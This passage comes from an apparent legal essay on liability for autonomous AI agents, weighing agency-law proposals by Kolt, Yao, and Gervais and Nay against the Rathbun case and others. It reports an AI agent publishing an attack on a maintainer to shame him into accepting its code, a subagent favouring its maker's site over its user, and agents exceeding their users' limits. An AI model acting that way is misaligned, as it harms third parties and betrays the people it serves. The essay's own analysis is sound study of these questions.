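In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the law on human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, as a guide to AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them directly. An agent's instructions are always incomplete. An agent told only to make $1 million from a client's $100,000 investment has to work out which methods the client would accept. The law requires a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes to ask for clarification. A human assistant in Heyneman's case would surely have woken him or waited until morning.

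Human agents also owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Kolt notes only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that make them have interests too. The subagent that offered Victor a free listing on its maker's trading site would have breached this duty if it had been Nora's human broker.

The rules on delegation fit AI less well. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the client's consent or in an emergency, and must then answer to the client for what the subagent does. Nora's AI assistant passed her request to a subagent, but the assistant can't be liable for anything, so it can't answer for the subagent. Any responsibility it would have had must fall on Nora or the companies that supplied the systems.

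Kolt warns against applying the rules on independent contractors too simply. If people are less liable the less they control an agent, they have a reason not to control it. This is a serious problem for Yao's comparison with a roofer. Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask questions, and it would be perverse if that instruction helped them in court. Yao tries to prevent this by counting autonomy that a user knowingly grants as possible negligence, but that user still starts from a better position than one who supervised the work and made a mistake.

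Agency law also makes a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training, keeping or supervising an agent. Kolt thinks a similar rule could cover people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, the operator's failure to review the blog would count directly against them. Keeping the agent running for six days would also count against them, but only for harm they could still have prevented in that time.

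### The Rathbun case under two proposals

Yao and Gervais and Nay agree about the operator's responsibility if the operator secretly ordered the attack. They differ most if the agent acted without direction, which Shambaugh thinks is most likely.

| What the log shows | Yao | Gervais and Nay |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | Operator liable | Operator liable |
| The agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted | Operator not automatically liable, but may be negligent; developer may be liable for allowing unreviewed posts | Operator probably liable, because the attack served a broad task |
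| The agent dropped its task and attacked him for another purpose | Operator not liable for the agent's conduct; developer strictly liable | Harder to link to the operator's task; operator may still be reckless |

Yao splits the case into stages. The operator's instructions begin as collaborative planning, writing the attack moves towards drift, and publishing it raises the question of confirmation again. But Yao's test may not support calling the writing drift. If Shambaugh is right that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, then a chain of smaller goals connects the attack to the operator's instructions. The attack would be an unauthorized means to the operator's goal, like the sponsorship in Davos.

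The operator's liability could then depend on whether the log contains an entry like "pressure the maintainer to reconsider" or one like "expose the maintainer". This seems a poor basis for deciding who pays, since the operator made the same choices and Shambaugh suffered the same harm either way. The log may also not exist. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did, and Shambaugh could see only its actions on GitHub. Yao would let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, which may well be the operator here.

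For Gervais and Nay, the wording of the log matters less, because the operator told the agent to blog and answer comments, and it answered a comment on its blog. An employer who gave an employee those duties and refused to discuss them would have little basis for claiming that the employee had gone beyond the job.

Their approach gives the better result here, because the operator set up the agent, gave it accounts and dismissed its questions. It is less fair to someone who buys a finished product and sets sensible limits that the product then exceeds. Unlike an employer, who can train or dismiss an employee, a customer can't retrain an AI model. If Heyneman had no way to make his agent get approval before it made promises, Yao's focus on the developer seems fairer.

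Kolt suggests choosing between them by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Rathbun's operator could have prevented the attack by reading the blog posts first. In Davos, much depends on which controls the product offered and whether Heyneman used them. Anthropic could have cut off its model's internet access before the false tip, and it has the money to pay for any harm.

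To get compensation, Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator is, and the operator may not have the money to pay him. The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh has chosen not to publish the clues he found about their identity. He wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator. Kolt discusses a similar proposal for AI agents to carry identifiers and keep records of what they do.
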